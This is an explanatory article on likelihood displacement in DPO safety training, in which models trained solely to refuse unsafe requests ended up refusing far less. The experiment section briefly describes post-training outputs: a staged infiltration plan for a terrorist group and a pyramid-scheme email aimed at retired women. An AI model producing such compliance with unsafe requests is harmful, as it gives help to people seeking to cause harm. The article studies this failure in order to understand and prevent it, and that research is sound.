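# Loss of refusals through likelihood displacement in DPO safety training

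## Refusals, preference pairs and the DPO objective

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses ranked by people or other models. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two small models solely to refuse unsafe requests. Both models refused less often afterwards, because probability had moved from refusals to harmful answers.

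Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce good example answers. Preference training usually comes last and adjusts the model based on which of two answers someone preferred. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests mostly in the stages after pretraining.

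For some years the standard form of preference training was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, with the kind of loss used for classifiers. DPO needs no reward model or reinforcement learning, takes less compute and is simpler to run.

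### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

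Here $y_k$ is the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. Products of many numbers below one get very small, so researchers work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A log-probability of 0 means certainty. Ten tokens with a probability of about 13.5 per cent each give a log-probability of -20, or roughly two chances in a billion. Long responses have far lower log-probabilities, so any particular paragraph is unlikely.

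The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so any probability one response loses must go to others. The model samples its response to an unsafe request from this distribution, so the chance that it refuses is the combined probability of every response that amounts to a refusal, however it is worded. Training can therefore make one particular refusal much less likely without changing the chance that the model refuses, provided that the lost probability goes to other refusals.

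### What counts as a refusal

A refusal declines an unsafe request, and harmful compliance gives the help requested. Many responses do some of both. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of unsafe requests that Razin and colleagues also used, classifies responses by content. A response counts as compliance if it contains substantial material that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or an ethical warning. Any other response counts as a refusal, even if it begins by agreeing to help but then provides nothing useful.

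The refusal rate is the share of unsafe prompts to which a judge labels the model's sampled response a refusal. Xie and colleagues built a benchmark of 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 risk categories. They also collected more than 7,000 human judgments and fine-tuned small language models on them to act as judges. The best of these judges matched the human labels more than 80 per cent of the time, about as well as much larger models. A difference of a few points in refusal rate can therefore come from the judge's errors as easily as from the model's behaviour.

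### Where preference pairs come from

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one preferred and one dispreferred. In Rafailov and colleagues' basic recipe, developers sample two responses to each prompt from the model before preference training, and people choose the better one. Such pairs are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained generated both responses. Developers can also reuse a fixed dataset whose responses came from other models or from human writers. In that case, the recipe begins with SFT on the preferred responses, so that the model starts preference training closer to the text it will learn from.

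The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of making preference pairs for safety training. In one, the preferred response was a human-written refusal and the dispreferred response was the model's own answer. In the other, the developers used a system prompt (a standing instruction ahead of the conversation) to get the model to write the refusal. The model already gave the human-written refusals a low probability, and according to the report, training it towards them inflated the refusal rate and made it forget earlier training. The model's own refusals had neither side effect. This failure is the opposite of the one Razin and colleagues found, but it also shows that two sets of pairs that appear to teach the same lesson can train different behaviour.

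A preference label ranks one response above the other but doesn't show whether either is good. The two responses can also be of the same kind. When developers sample twice from a model that already refuses most unsafe requests, they will often get two refusals, and the labelling procedure still has to rank one above the other.

### The loss and the margin

DPO starts from the objective of RLHF. That objective is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before preference training. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

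$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They then put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons in which the chance that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss for the language model itself, with $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the dispreferred one:

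$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right] \right)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ is often small. The Index SLM developers set it to 0.1. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) chose the same value in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* after trying values from 0.05 to 1.

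Regrouping the terms makes the loss easier to read. Let the margin $M$ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred response, and let $M_{\text{ref}}$ be the same quantity for the reference model. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(M - M_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The reference model does not change during training, so $M_{\text{ref}}$ is fixed for each pair and training can alter only $M$. (Some papers, including *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), use "margin" for the whole quantity inside $\sigma$.) If training starts from a copy of the reference model, $M$ initially equals $M_{\text{ref}}$, and the loss on every pair is $-\log \frac{1}{2}$, or about 0.693. As a pair's margin $M$ increases, its loss falls and it has less influence on the model's updates.

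An invented example with $\beta = 0.1$ shows what the loss leaves out. The preferred response starts at a log-probability of -20 and the dispreferred response at -22. The table shows two ways training might go.

| | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred log-probability | -20 | -30 | -10 |
| Dispreferred log-probability | -22 | -52 | -32 |
| Margin | 2 | 22 | 22 |
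| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

In both outcomes the margin has grown by 20, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.1 \times 20) = 0.127$. In outcome B the preferred response has become about 22,000 times more likely ($e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$), as intended. In outcome A it has become about 22,000 times less likely, but the loss is just as low because the dispreferred response fell much further. The two outcomes can't be distinguished by monitoring only the loss or the margin.

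A log-probability cannot rise above 0, so the preferred response in the example could add at most 20 to the margin, while the dispreferred response's log-probability can keep falling without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly argues that driving the dispreferred probability towards zero optimizes the objective whatever the probability of the preferred response. The reference model does not prevent this, because it enters the DPO loss only as one constant per pair, whereas the KL penalty in the original objective covers the whole distribution of responses.

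Rafailov and colleagues wrote that a DPO update raises the *relative* log-probability of the preferred response, which describes the loss correctly. They also split the gradient into a part that increases the likelihood of the preferred response and a part that decreases the likelihood of the dispreferred one. Each part has that effect when applied alone, but the same weights produce both responses, so an update that makes one less likely can also make the other less likely.

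Real training runs fairly often look like outcome A. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, through 1,000 passes over 100 pairs from a public preference dataset. The average log-probability fell from -247.2 to -308.3 for the preferred responses and from -258.9 to -436.9 for the dispreferred ones, so the margin grew from 11.7 to 128.6. Few developers would train for so long on so little data, and the size of these drops doesn't show how large they would be in ordinary practice. The pattern also appears on test data, where *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports a sharp drop for both kinds of response.

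A wide margin can also come with no change in behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one run the training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 held-out requests. The paper's explanation is that the margin compares two fixed texts, while refusal depends on the first tokens the model itself generates. That model never learned to refuse, which is a different failure from losing refusals it already had.

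### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues named the pattern in outcome A likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset. They use the term in the same way for a single pair.

Likelihood displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite. Suppose the preferred response to a request for help with a burglary is "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." The displacement is benign if the probability moves to "That isn't something I can assist with", since the refusal rate does not change, but catastrophic if it moves to burglary instructions. The loss and the margin can be the same in both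 cases, and which one occurs depends on how the model represents the responses internally. Safety is a useful test partly because a judge can sort the responses into refusals and compliance, whereas for most kinds of prompt it is hard to say whether the responses that gained probability are better or worse.

Razin and colleagues cite six papers from 2024 that had already observed preferred responses losing probability, which some researchers considered tolerable or even necessary. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave a mathematical reason in *From r to Q*. If the reference model has just gone through SFT on the preferred responses, those responses resemble its own samples. Averaged over the reference model's samples, the log of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's equals minus the KL divergence between the two, which is negative whenever they differ. The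 preferred responses should therefore lose probability on average whenever DPO changes the model. The same paper warned that probability then moves from all of the data to responses outside it, which could cause over-fitting. Razin and colleagues later found displacement without any SFT phase as well, so this argument cannot be the whole explanation.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the quality of Reddit post summaries improved at first as the preferred responses lost probability, and got worse only past a certain point. But when Pang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the correct solutions and reached 61.8 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 73.1 per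 cent when they added a term that rewards a high probability for the preferred response. However, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that a similar term made results worse.

Razin and colleagues also count the losses on maths as catastrophic displacement, but consider them unsurprising. A maths problem has few correct answers, so almost any probability they lose goes to wrong ones. But an unsafe request has many acceptable refusals, so one might have expected the probability lost by one refusal to go to another.

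## The experiment in which refusal training lowered refusal rates

Razin and colleagues tested this on two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. Google's Gemma-2B-IT has about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct has about 8 billion. Both companies had safety-trained their models before releasing them in 2024. The researchers then used DPO to try to make each model refuse more often.

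Developers face the same task when they want to make a finished model safer. They also face it when they run preference training in rounds and sample new pairs from the latest model each time, because from the second round on the model already refuses many requests.

Safety training usually runs alongside training for helpfulness, and developers accept some harmful compliance to reduce needless refusals. Razin and colleagues trained only for refusal, with no harmless prompts and no attempt to keep the models helpful, so this tradeoff cannot explain the fall in refusals.

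### How the researchers built the pairs

The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, which had 450 unsafe instructions at the time (the published version has 440). The researchers dropped 15 prompts that did not have both a human-labelled refusal and a human-labelled compliance, because a later comparison needed one of each. They put 85 per cent of the remaining 435 prompts (about 370) in a training set and the other 15 per cent (about 65) in a test set.

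Each model then wrote two responses to every prompt, each up to 512 tokens long, at a temperature of 1. This setting leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, so the responses were sampled from the same distribution that DPO would later change. Because each model wrote its own responses, each had its own dataset, made up entirely of on-policy pairs.

The judge model that Xie and colleagues had trained for SORRY-Bench labelled each response as a refusal or not. If one response refused and the other complied, the refusal became the preferred response. If both got the same label, PairRM, a publicly available reward model that compares two answers to the same prompt, chose the preferred one.

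This procedure produces three types of pair. In a mixed pair, one response refuses and the other complies, and the refusal is labelled as preferred. In a two-refusal pair, the preferred response is the refusal that PairRM ranks higher. A two-compliance pair contains no refusal, so even its preferred response complies with the harmful request. Only the mixed pairs show a preference for refusing over complying, which is what the training was meant to teach.

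### Why most pairs contained two refusals

A short calculation shows how few mixed pairs this method can produce. Suppose a model refuses any unsafe prompt with probability $p$, independently for each of its two responses. It then refuses twice with probability $p^2$, refuses exactly once (a mixed pair) with probability $2p(1-p)$, and complies twice with probability $(1-p)^2$. The first two rows of the table use the two models' refusal rates before training.

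| Refusal probability | Two-refusal pairs | Mixed pairs | Two-compliance pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.744 (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | 55% | 38% | 7% |
| 0.805 (Gemma-2B-IT) | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 2% | 0.01% |

Razin and colleagues found two refusals for over 70 per cent of the prompts, a higher share than the first two rows of the table predict. The simple model underestimates this share because it assumes the same refusal probability for every prompt, whereas a real language model refuses some requests nearly every time and grants others nearly every time. In the extreme case, a model that always refused 74.4 per cent of the prompts and never refused the rest would produce 74.4 per cent two-refusal pairs and no mixed pairs. In general, if the refusal probability varies across prompts with variance $V$, the share of two-refusal pairs is $V$ higher than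 in the table and the share of mixed pairs is $2V$ lower.

The published numbers give a rough upper limit on how many mixed pairs were left. A mixed pair contains one refusal, so the refusal rate equals the share of two-refusal pairs plus half the share of mixed pairs. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4 per cent of the time and at least 70 per cent of its pairs had two refusals, then at most 8.8 per cent were mixed, or about 33 pairs out of 370, and at least 21 per cent were two-compliance pairs. For Gemma-2B-IT, the same calculation gives at most 21 per cent mixed pairs.

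These figures are estimates, because the researchers measured refusal rates at a temperature of 0.7 but sampled the pairs at a temperature of 1, and because the 70 per cent may not apply to each dataset separately. Still, probably fewer than one in ten of Llama's pairs contained one refusal and one compliant answer, while about one in five ranked one harmful answer above another.

Mixed pairs become scarcer as a model gets safer. At a refusal rate of 95 per cent, independent sampling gives 9.5 per cent mixed pairs, or fewer if the refusal rate varies between prompts. Getting 370 mixed pairs from such a model would require sampling responses to at least 3,900 prompts, compared with about 970 for a model that refuses 74.4 per cent of the time. If a first round of training succeeds, the next round's data will therefore contain fewer mixed pairs and a larger share of two-refusal pairs. This prediction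 comes from arithmetic, and Razin and colleagues did not test it because they trained for only one round.

### The training run

The researchers trained each model for one epoch (one pass through the training set) in batches of 32 pairs. With one weight update per batch, each run came to about 12 updates. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 and formatted the prompts with each model's default chat template.

The researchers used the RMSProp optimizer, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. The length of each step therefore depends mainly on the learning rate, which they choose. With only 12 steps, the learning rate largely determines how far the weights can move from their starting values.

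To choose the learning rate, the researchers tried five values from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$, with three runs of each, and kept the largest value that gave stable training, meaning that the loss was lower after the epoch than before it. They did not use refusal rates to choose the value. For both models, they chose $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the second-largest of the five.

Afterwards each model answered the prompts again, this time at a temperature of 0.7, and the same judge labelled the answers.

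### What happened to the refusals

The refusal rates of both models fell sharply on the prompts they had trained on.

| | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before DPO | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| Refusal rate after DPO | 54.8% | 33.4% |
| Change in refusal rate | -25.7 points | -41.0 points |
| Change in mean preferred log-probability, DPO | -59.2 | -48.1 |
| Change in mean preferred log-probability, IPO | -73.4 | -65.9 |

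After training, Gemma-2B-IT refused roughly 95 fewer of its 370 training prompts, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct roughly 150 fewer. Llama complied with about a quarter of the unsafe requests before training and two thirds afterwards. These drops are more surprising because models usually do best on the data they trained on.

Razin and colleagues report similar drops on the test prompts, so the models also complied more often with unsafe requests that had not appeared in training. With only 65 test prompts, the difference between two refusal rates in a single run has a standard error of about 8 points. Drops of 26 and 41 points are much larger than that, but the test set is too small to reveal a moderate difference between the trained prompts and the new ones.

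The loss fell during training while the preferred responses became much less likely, which is likelihood displacement. A fall of 48.1 in log-probability makes a response about $10^{21}$ times less likely. The change per token is much smaller, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If the response has 50 tokens, each token became about 2.6 times less likely on average. The figures are means over three runs, and Llama's runs varied much more than Gemma's, with standard deviations of 22.1 and 5.3.

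These averages cover every preferred response in the training set, including the harmful ones from two-compliance pairs, so they don't isolate what happened to refusals. They also don't track how many refusals each model lost, since Gemma's preferred responses lost more log-probability than Llama's, but Llama lost more refusals. The evidence that probability moved to harmful compliance comes from the refusal rates and the responses the models wrote after training.

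Razin and colleagues print one example of such a response for each model. Each answers a training prompt that the model had originally refused twice. One prompt asked Gemma-2B-IT how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. Its original refusals were one sentence each. After DPO, it wrote a plan in numbered stages that began with recruitment and went on to logistics. The other prompt asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for an email inviting retired women into a healthcare pyramid scheme. After DPO, it wrote the email, with a subject line and a warm appeal to the reader's health.

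Llama's two initial refusals differ only in the wording of the first sentence. Both decline to help with an email for a pyramid scheme and end with the same offer to help with something else. PairRM ranked one of them higher, and DPO then trained the model to widen the gap between their likelihoods. A person reading the pair would see nothing in it that could teach a model to write the email.

### Ruling out the reward model and the loss function

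PairRM might have caused the problem if it favoured refusals that sounded half-willing. A reward model trained on general preferences might well score softer, more accommodating refusals higher, and a model trained on thousands of such choices could become more accommodating itself. The judge's mistakes would add to this, because if it labelled a partly helpful answer as a refusal, PairRM would have to compare that answer with a real refusal and might rank the helpful one higher.

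Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random instead of using the reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. Random choices between refusals don't consistently favor any tone or wording, but the refusal rate still fell. The reward model's systematic preferences were therefore not needed to cause the loss. Training a model to separate two responses of the same type was enough.

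They also repeated the experiment with IPO (identity preference optimization), a related preference loss. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas IPO penalises the squared distance between the growth in the margin and a fixed target. The preferred responses lost even more log-probability under IPO than under DPO, and refusal rates fell again. Both losses depend on the two responses only through the margin, so IPO allows displacement just as DPO does. The researchers reused DPO's learning rates without tuning IPO separately, so any weakness in that choice affects both sets of runs.

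### Weaknesses of the design

The learning rate is the most serious of these. Razin and colleagues chose the largest value that passed their stability test, which was lenient because it only required the loss to end below its starting point. Their other DPO experiments, on single-word answers and general preference data, used $10^{-7}$, 50 times smaller than the rate in the safety experiment, and they reported that somewhat higher and lower values led to similar results. For the safety experiment, they tried smaller learning rates while tuning but report refusal rates only for the value they chose. A smaller learning rate might have led to fewer lost refusals, or it might have changed the models very little in 12 updates.

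A high learning rate cannot fully explain the drop, though. With the same pairs and learning rate, adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop, so 12 updates of that size do not lower the refusal rate by themselves. In practice, a developer might tune by the loss alone, and would then have picked the same setting.

Harmful preferred responses were not necessary for the loss of refusals. Razin and colleagues describe the models as trained solely to refuse. That was the aim, but in training pairs with two compliant responses, the preferred response was harmful. DPO can raise the probability of a preferred response as well as lower it, so if one in five of Llama's pairs rewarded harmful compliance, some of the drop in refusals might be ordinary learning with no displacement involved. When the researchers trained only on pairs with two refusals, however, refusal rates fell just as they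 had on the full dataset.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training when it uses no preference loss. Razin and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which SFT on data that seemed harmless made models comply with more unsafe requests. Refusals may be fragile enough that many kinds of further training erode them. The run with the SFT term is evidence against the idea that any further training on these prompts would have lowered the refusal rate, but it doesn't show how much of the drop under plain DPO came from displacement and how much from this general fragility.

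The same automatic judge labelled the training pairs and measured the results, and it probably labelled some responses wrongly. Errors that are equally common before and after training cannot produce a drop, and they make a real drop look smaller. Let $m$ be the share of refusals that the judge mistakes for compliance, and $f$ the share of compliant answers that it mistakes for refusals. If neither changes during training, the measured drop in the refusal rate is the true drop multiplied by $1 - m - f$, which is less than one.

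The judge's errors matter only if they changed with training. That would happen if DPO had taught the models to write in a style that the judge tends to mislabel as compliance. General damage to the models would more likely have raised the measured refusal rates, because SORRY-Bench counts any response without substantial help as a refusal, including gibberish. The two printed examples are fluent and plainly compliant. Using the same judge for training and evaluation should also have favoured higher refusal rates, since the models were trained on that judge's labels. But the reported refusal rates rely on the judge alone, and human labels for a sample of responses from before and after training would have settled the matter.

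The refusal rate also weights all unsafe prompts equally. SORRY-Bench covers topics that Xie and colleagues call potentially unsafe, and a request for a pyramid scheme email counts as much as a request for a terrorist group's plan. Razin and colleagues do not break down the lost refusals by topic, so the losses could be spread evenly or concentrated among milder requests, where a model's refusals are presumably least firm. The terrorism example shows that the model stopped refusing at least one serious request, although the published part of its answer is generic and would give little practical help. The refusal rate measures how often a model tries to help, which is only weak evidence of how dangerous the help is.

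The training and test prompts all came from this benchmark, which has ten prompts for each category of risk. With a random 85/15 split, almost every test prompt has several prompts from its own category in the training set. The similar drops on the test set therefore show that the loss of refusals spreads to new prompts on familiar topics, but not whether it spreads to other datasets, longer conversations or requests disguised to get past a model's refusals.

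The experiment was also much smaller than commercial training. The runs used about 370 pairs and no other data, while companies typically mix safety pairs with much more data on helpfulness, coding and other tasks in preference training. The extra data might dilute the effect of the two-refusal pairs, or it might cause displacement of its own. Both models were small even for 2024, and two models are too few to show how the effect changes with size. Llama, the larger one, lost more refusals, but the models also differ in developer, earlier safety training and starting refusal rate.

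Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO always has this effect. They point out that developers have successfully used DPO and similar methods to align many language models, such as the Llama 3 family, which includes one of their two test models. They call for research to find other settings in which displacement is catastrophic.

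## Why probability can move from refusing to complying

The refusals in the safety experiment were whole sentences, and a model can word a refusal in too many ways for anyone to list every response that gained the probability they lost. Razin and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with single-token answers, so they could see exactly where the probability went. The experiment tested other researchers' earlier explanations too, which attributed likelihood displacement to limited model capacity, training with many pairs or long responses, or the SFT phase before DPO. Displacement still occurred when an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with one-token answers, and when Razin and colleagues left out the SFT phase.

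### The one-token experiments

The prompts came from Persona, a public dataset of statements that express particular attitudes. Razin and colleagues took 1,000 statements for or against the idea that the ends justify the means, and asked each model whether it would say them. In a short SFT phase, they trained each model to answer the statements in favour with "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps", and those against with "Yes", "Yeah", "Sure", "Certainly" or "Absolutely".

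Each DPO run then took 100 steps on one prompt and one preference pair. The researchers made ten runs per pair with randomly chosen prompts and kept only those in which the loss fell at every step, leaving five to ten per pair. They used the pretrained versions of Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, which lack the companies' chat training, and OLMo-1B, a small open research model.

| Model | Training pair | Largest fall of the preferred token | Gainers with a different meaning |
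|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings, some of the probability lost by the preferred answer went to answers that meant the opposite. For example, OLMo-1B, trained to say "No" rather than "Never", temporarily became more likely to say "Yes". When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred word, such as "yes" without the capital.

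The falls in the table are the largest between any two steps of a run, not the net change, so they may be temporary. After five steps, "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most probability in all eight runs that trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", with an average gain of 0.40. By step 25 it was no longer in the top three, and "no" with a space in front had gained 0.90. At step 100, nearly all the gains went to two spellings of "no" that begin with a space. The model treats these as different tokens from "No", but they mean the same to a reader, so the displacement had become benign.

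In four of the six rows, the preferred token was among the three tokens whose probability rose most over the full 100 steps, in every run. "Sure" finished 0.86 above its starting probability on average, so its fall from 0.98 to 0.39 happened during an overall rise. Those runs don't count as displacement if it is defined by comparing the model before and after training.

Gains in probability for tokens with the opposite meaning were also consistent only in OLMo-1B. In Gemma-2B, "yes" reached the top three in two of ten runs and "Yeah" in one. In Llama-3-8B, "No", "Never" and "Maybe" each reached the top three in one of five runs.

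Without the SFT phase, every preferred token still lost between 0.10 and 0.99 in probability at some point. Tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability only in Gemma-2B. In most runs that trained it to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" gained 0.40 in the first five steps before "No" recovered. The OLMo-1B result was much the same with the IPO loss. "Yes" had gained 0.50 by step 25 in all ten runs, and spellings of "no" had replaced it by step 100. Gemma-2B's preferred tokens fell by no more than 0.03 on average at any point under IPO, and by step 100 they had gained at least 0.85.

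The one-token runs are therefore good evidence that DPO can push a model towards the opposite of the preferred answer, even when nothing in the data favours that opposite answer, but only weak evidence that the shift lasts.

### How one update changes every token

The last step of a language model's computation is simple enough to analyse exactly. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its unembedding vector $W_z$. The token's score is the dot product $W_z \cdot h$ (multiply matching entries and add them up), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

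$$\pi(z \mid x) = \frac{e^{W_z \cdot h}}{\sum_{z'} e^{W_{z'} \cdot h}}$$

For one-token answers the denominator is the same for both responses, so it cancels from the margin. Let $d$ be the preferred token's unembedding vector minus the dispreferred token's:

$$d = W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}, \qquad M = d \cdot h$$

Training increases $d \cdot h$ by moving $W_{y^+}$ towards $h$, $W_{y^-}$ away from $h$, and $h$ in the direction of $d$. The first two changes affect only the scores of the two tokens in the pair. But every token's score depends on $h$, so moving $h$ along $d$ raises the score of any token whose unembedding vector points the same way as $d$, even if that token never appears in the training data.

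Working out all three changes gives the rate at which each token's log-probability moves:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi(z \mid x) \;\propto\; W_z \cdot d \;-\; \sum_{z'} \pi(z' \mid x)\, W_{z'} \cdot d \;+\; c_z \lVert h \rVert^2$$

The sum is the average of $W \cdot d$ over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The movement of $h$ raises a token's probability only if its $W_z \cdot d$ is above this average. The last term is the effect of changing the two unembedding vectors, and $\lVert h \rVert^2$ is the squared length of $h$. The coefficient $c_z$ of $\lVert h \rVert^2$ is $\pi(y^- \mid x) - \pi(y^+ \mid x)$ for most tokens, one more for the preferred token and one less for the dispreferred token. The constant of proportionality is positive, is the same for every token, and equals $\beta/2$ at the start of DPO.

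Applying this formula to the preferred token gives Theorem 1 in Razin and colleagues' paper. For that token, $W_z \cdot d$ equals the squared length of $W_{y^+}$ minus the product $W_{y^+} \cdot W_{y^-}$. That product grows as the two unembedding vectors point more in the same direction, which lowers the preferred token's rate. The rate also drops when other likely tokens align with $d$, because they raise the average.

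Theorem 2 covers the tokens outside the pair. They all have the same $c_z$, so their ranking depends only on $W_z \cdot d$. The tokens that gain most are those that align best with the difference between the two answers, and they need not resemble the preferred answer.

Razin and colleagues prove both theorems under two simplifications. They treat $h$ as a free parameter that training can move directly, although a real network computes $h$ through many layers of weights that all prompts share. They also treat training as continuous, with infinitely small steps. The theorems give the rate of change at one instant, not the model's state at the end of training.

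### A three-token example

An invented example has a vocabulary of three tokens with two-dimensional vectors. The hidden vector is $h = (0.25, 1)$, and in the training pair "No" is the preferred response and "Never" is the rejected one.

| Token | $W$ | Starting probability | $W \cdot d$ | $c \lVert h \rVert^2$ | Initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | (-2, 4) | 0.64 | 4 | 0.435 | -0.97 |
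| "Never" | (-4, 2) | 0.05 | -4 | -1.690 | -11.1 |
| "Yes" | (3, 2) | 0.30 | 10 | -0.627 | +3.97 |

The scores $W \cdot h$ are 3.5, 1 and 2.75, which give the probabilities in the table. The difference between the two unembedding vectors is $d = (-2, 4) - (-4, 2) = (2, 2)$. The weighted average of $W \cdot d$ is 5.401. The rate is then $4 - 5.401 + 0.435 = -0.97$ for "No" and $10 - 5.401 - 0.627 = 3.97$ for "Yes".

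The margin grows at a rate of $-0.97 + 11.1 \approx 10.1$, so training is going well by the measure that DPO optimizes. But "No" is losing probability, and "Yes" is gaining all the probability that the other two lose.

The first coordinate can be read as a scale from denial to assent, on which "Never" is a stronger denial than "No". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" therefore moves the hidden vector toward assent, and "Yes" lies furthest in that direction. This happens even though neither answer in the pair expresses assent.

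The result is different when a pair sets the two meanings against each other. With the same vectors and a preference for "No" over "Yes", both denials gain, with initial rates of +9.2 for "No" and +14.1 for "Never", while the rate for "Yes" is -21.9. Such a pair is the one-token counterpart of a mixed pair.

Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token can never lose probability if $h$ stays fixed and only the unembedding vectors change. In the example, only the $c \lVert h \rVert^2$ column would remain, and "No" would rise at a rate of 0.435. Razin and colleagues use this result to argue against an earlier explanation by Ren and Sutherland, who had suggested that pushing down the dispreferred answer squeezes probability into whatever is already likely. Ren and Sutherland's analysis kept $h$ fixed, in which case the push towards the preferred answer always outweighs the squeeze.

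Answers that are already likely still gain probability faster. The rates above apply to log-probabilities, and the change in a token's probability is its rate times its current probability. "Yes" starts at 0.30 and can gain a lot quickly, while a token at 0.0001 with the same rate would gain almost nothing. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a similar result for a single DPO step, in which probability can move to responses outside the pair that were already likely. For a chat model that refuses three requests in four, many of the most likely responses are other refusals, which would make the displacement benign. On prompts where harmful compliance was almost as likely as refusal, the probability would naturally move to compliance.

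### What happens after the first instant

The three-token model can be solved exactly beyond the first instant of training. With time rescaled, the training equations are $h' = d$ and $d' = 2h$. The table shows training on the pair "No" over "Never" with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Start | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.5 | 6.9 | 12.4 | 21.9 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.498 | 0.317 | 0.134 |
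| Probability of "No" | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

The probability of "Yes" overtakes that of "No" and peaks at about 0.55, then "No" recovers. The unembedding vector for "Yes" stays fixed because "Yes" is in neither response, while the vector for "No" keeps turning towards $h$ until "No" has the highest score. The loss falls steadily throughout.

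This resembles the one-token runs, where opposite-meaning tokens rose early and then faded. The safety runs, at about 12 updates each, may therefore have stopped during a bad phase that more training would have ended. Razin and colleagues report refusal rates only from before and after the full epoch, so their results can't show whether this happened. The idealised recovery also may not happen in a real network. In the GPT-2 run described earlier, the preferred responses were still less likely after 1,000 passes over the data than at the start.

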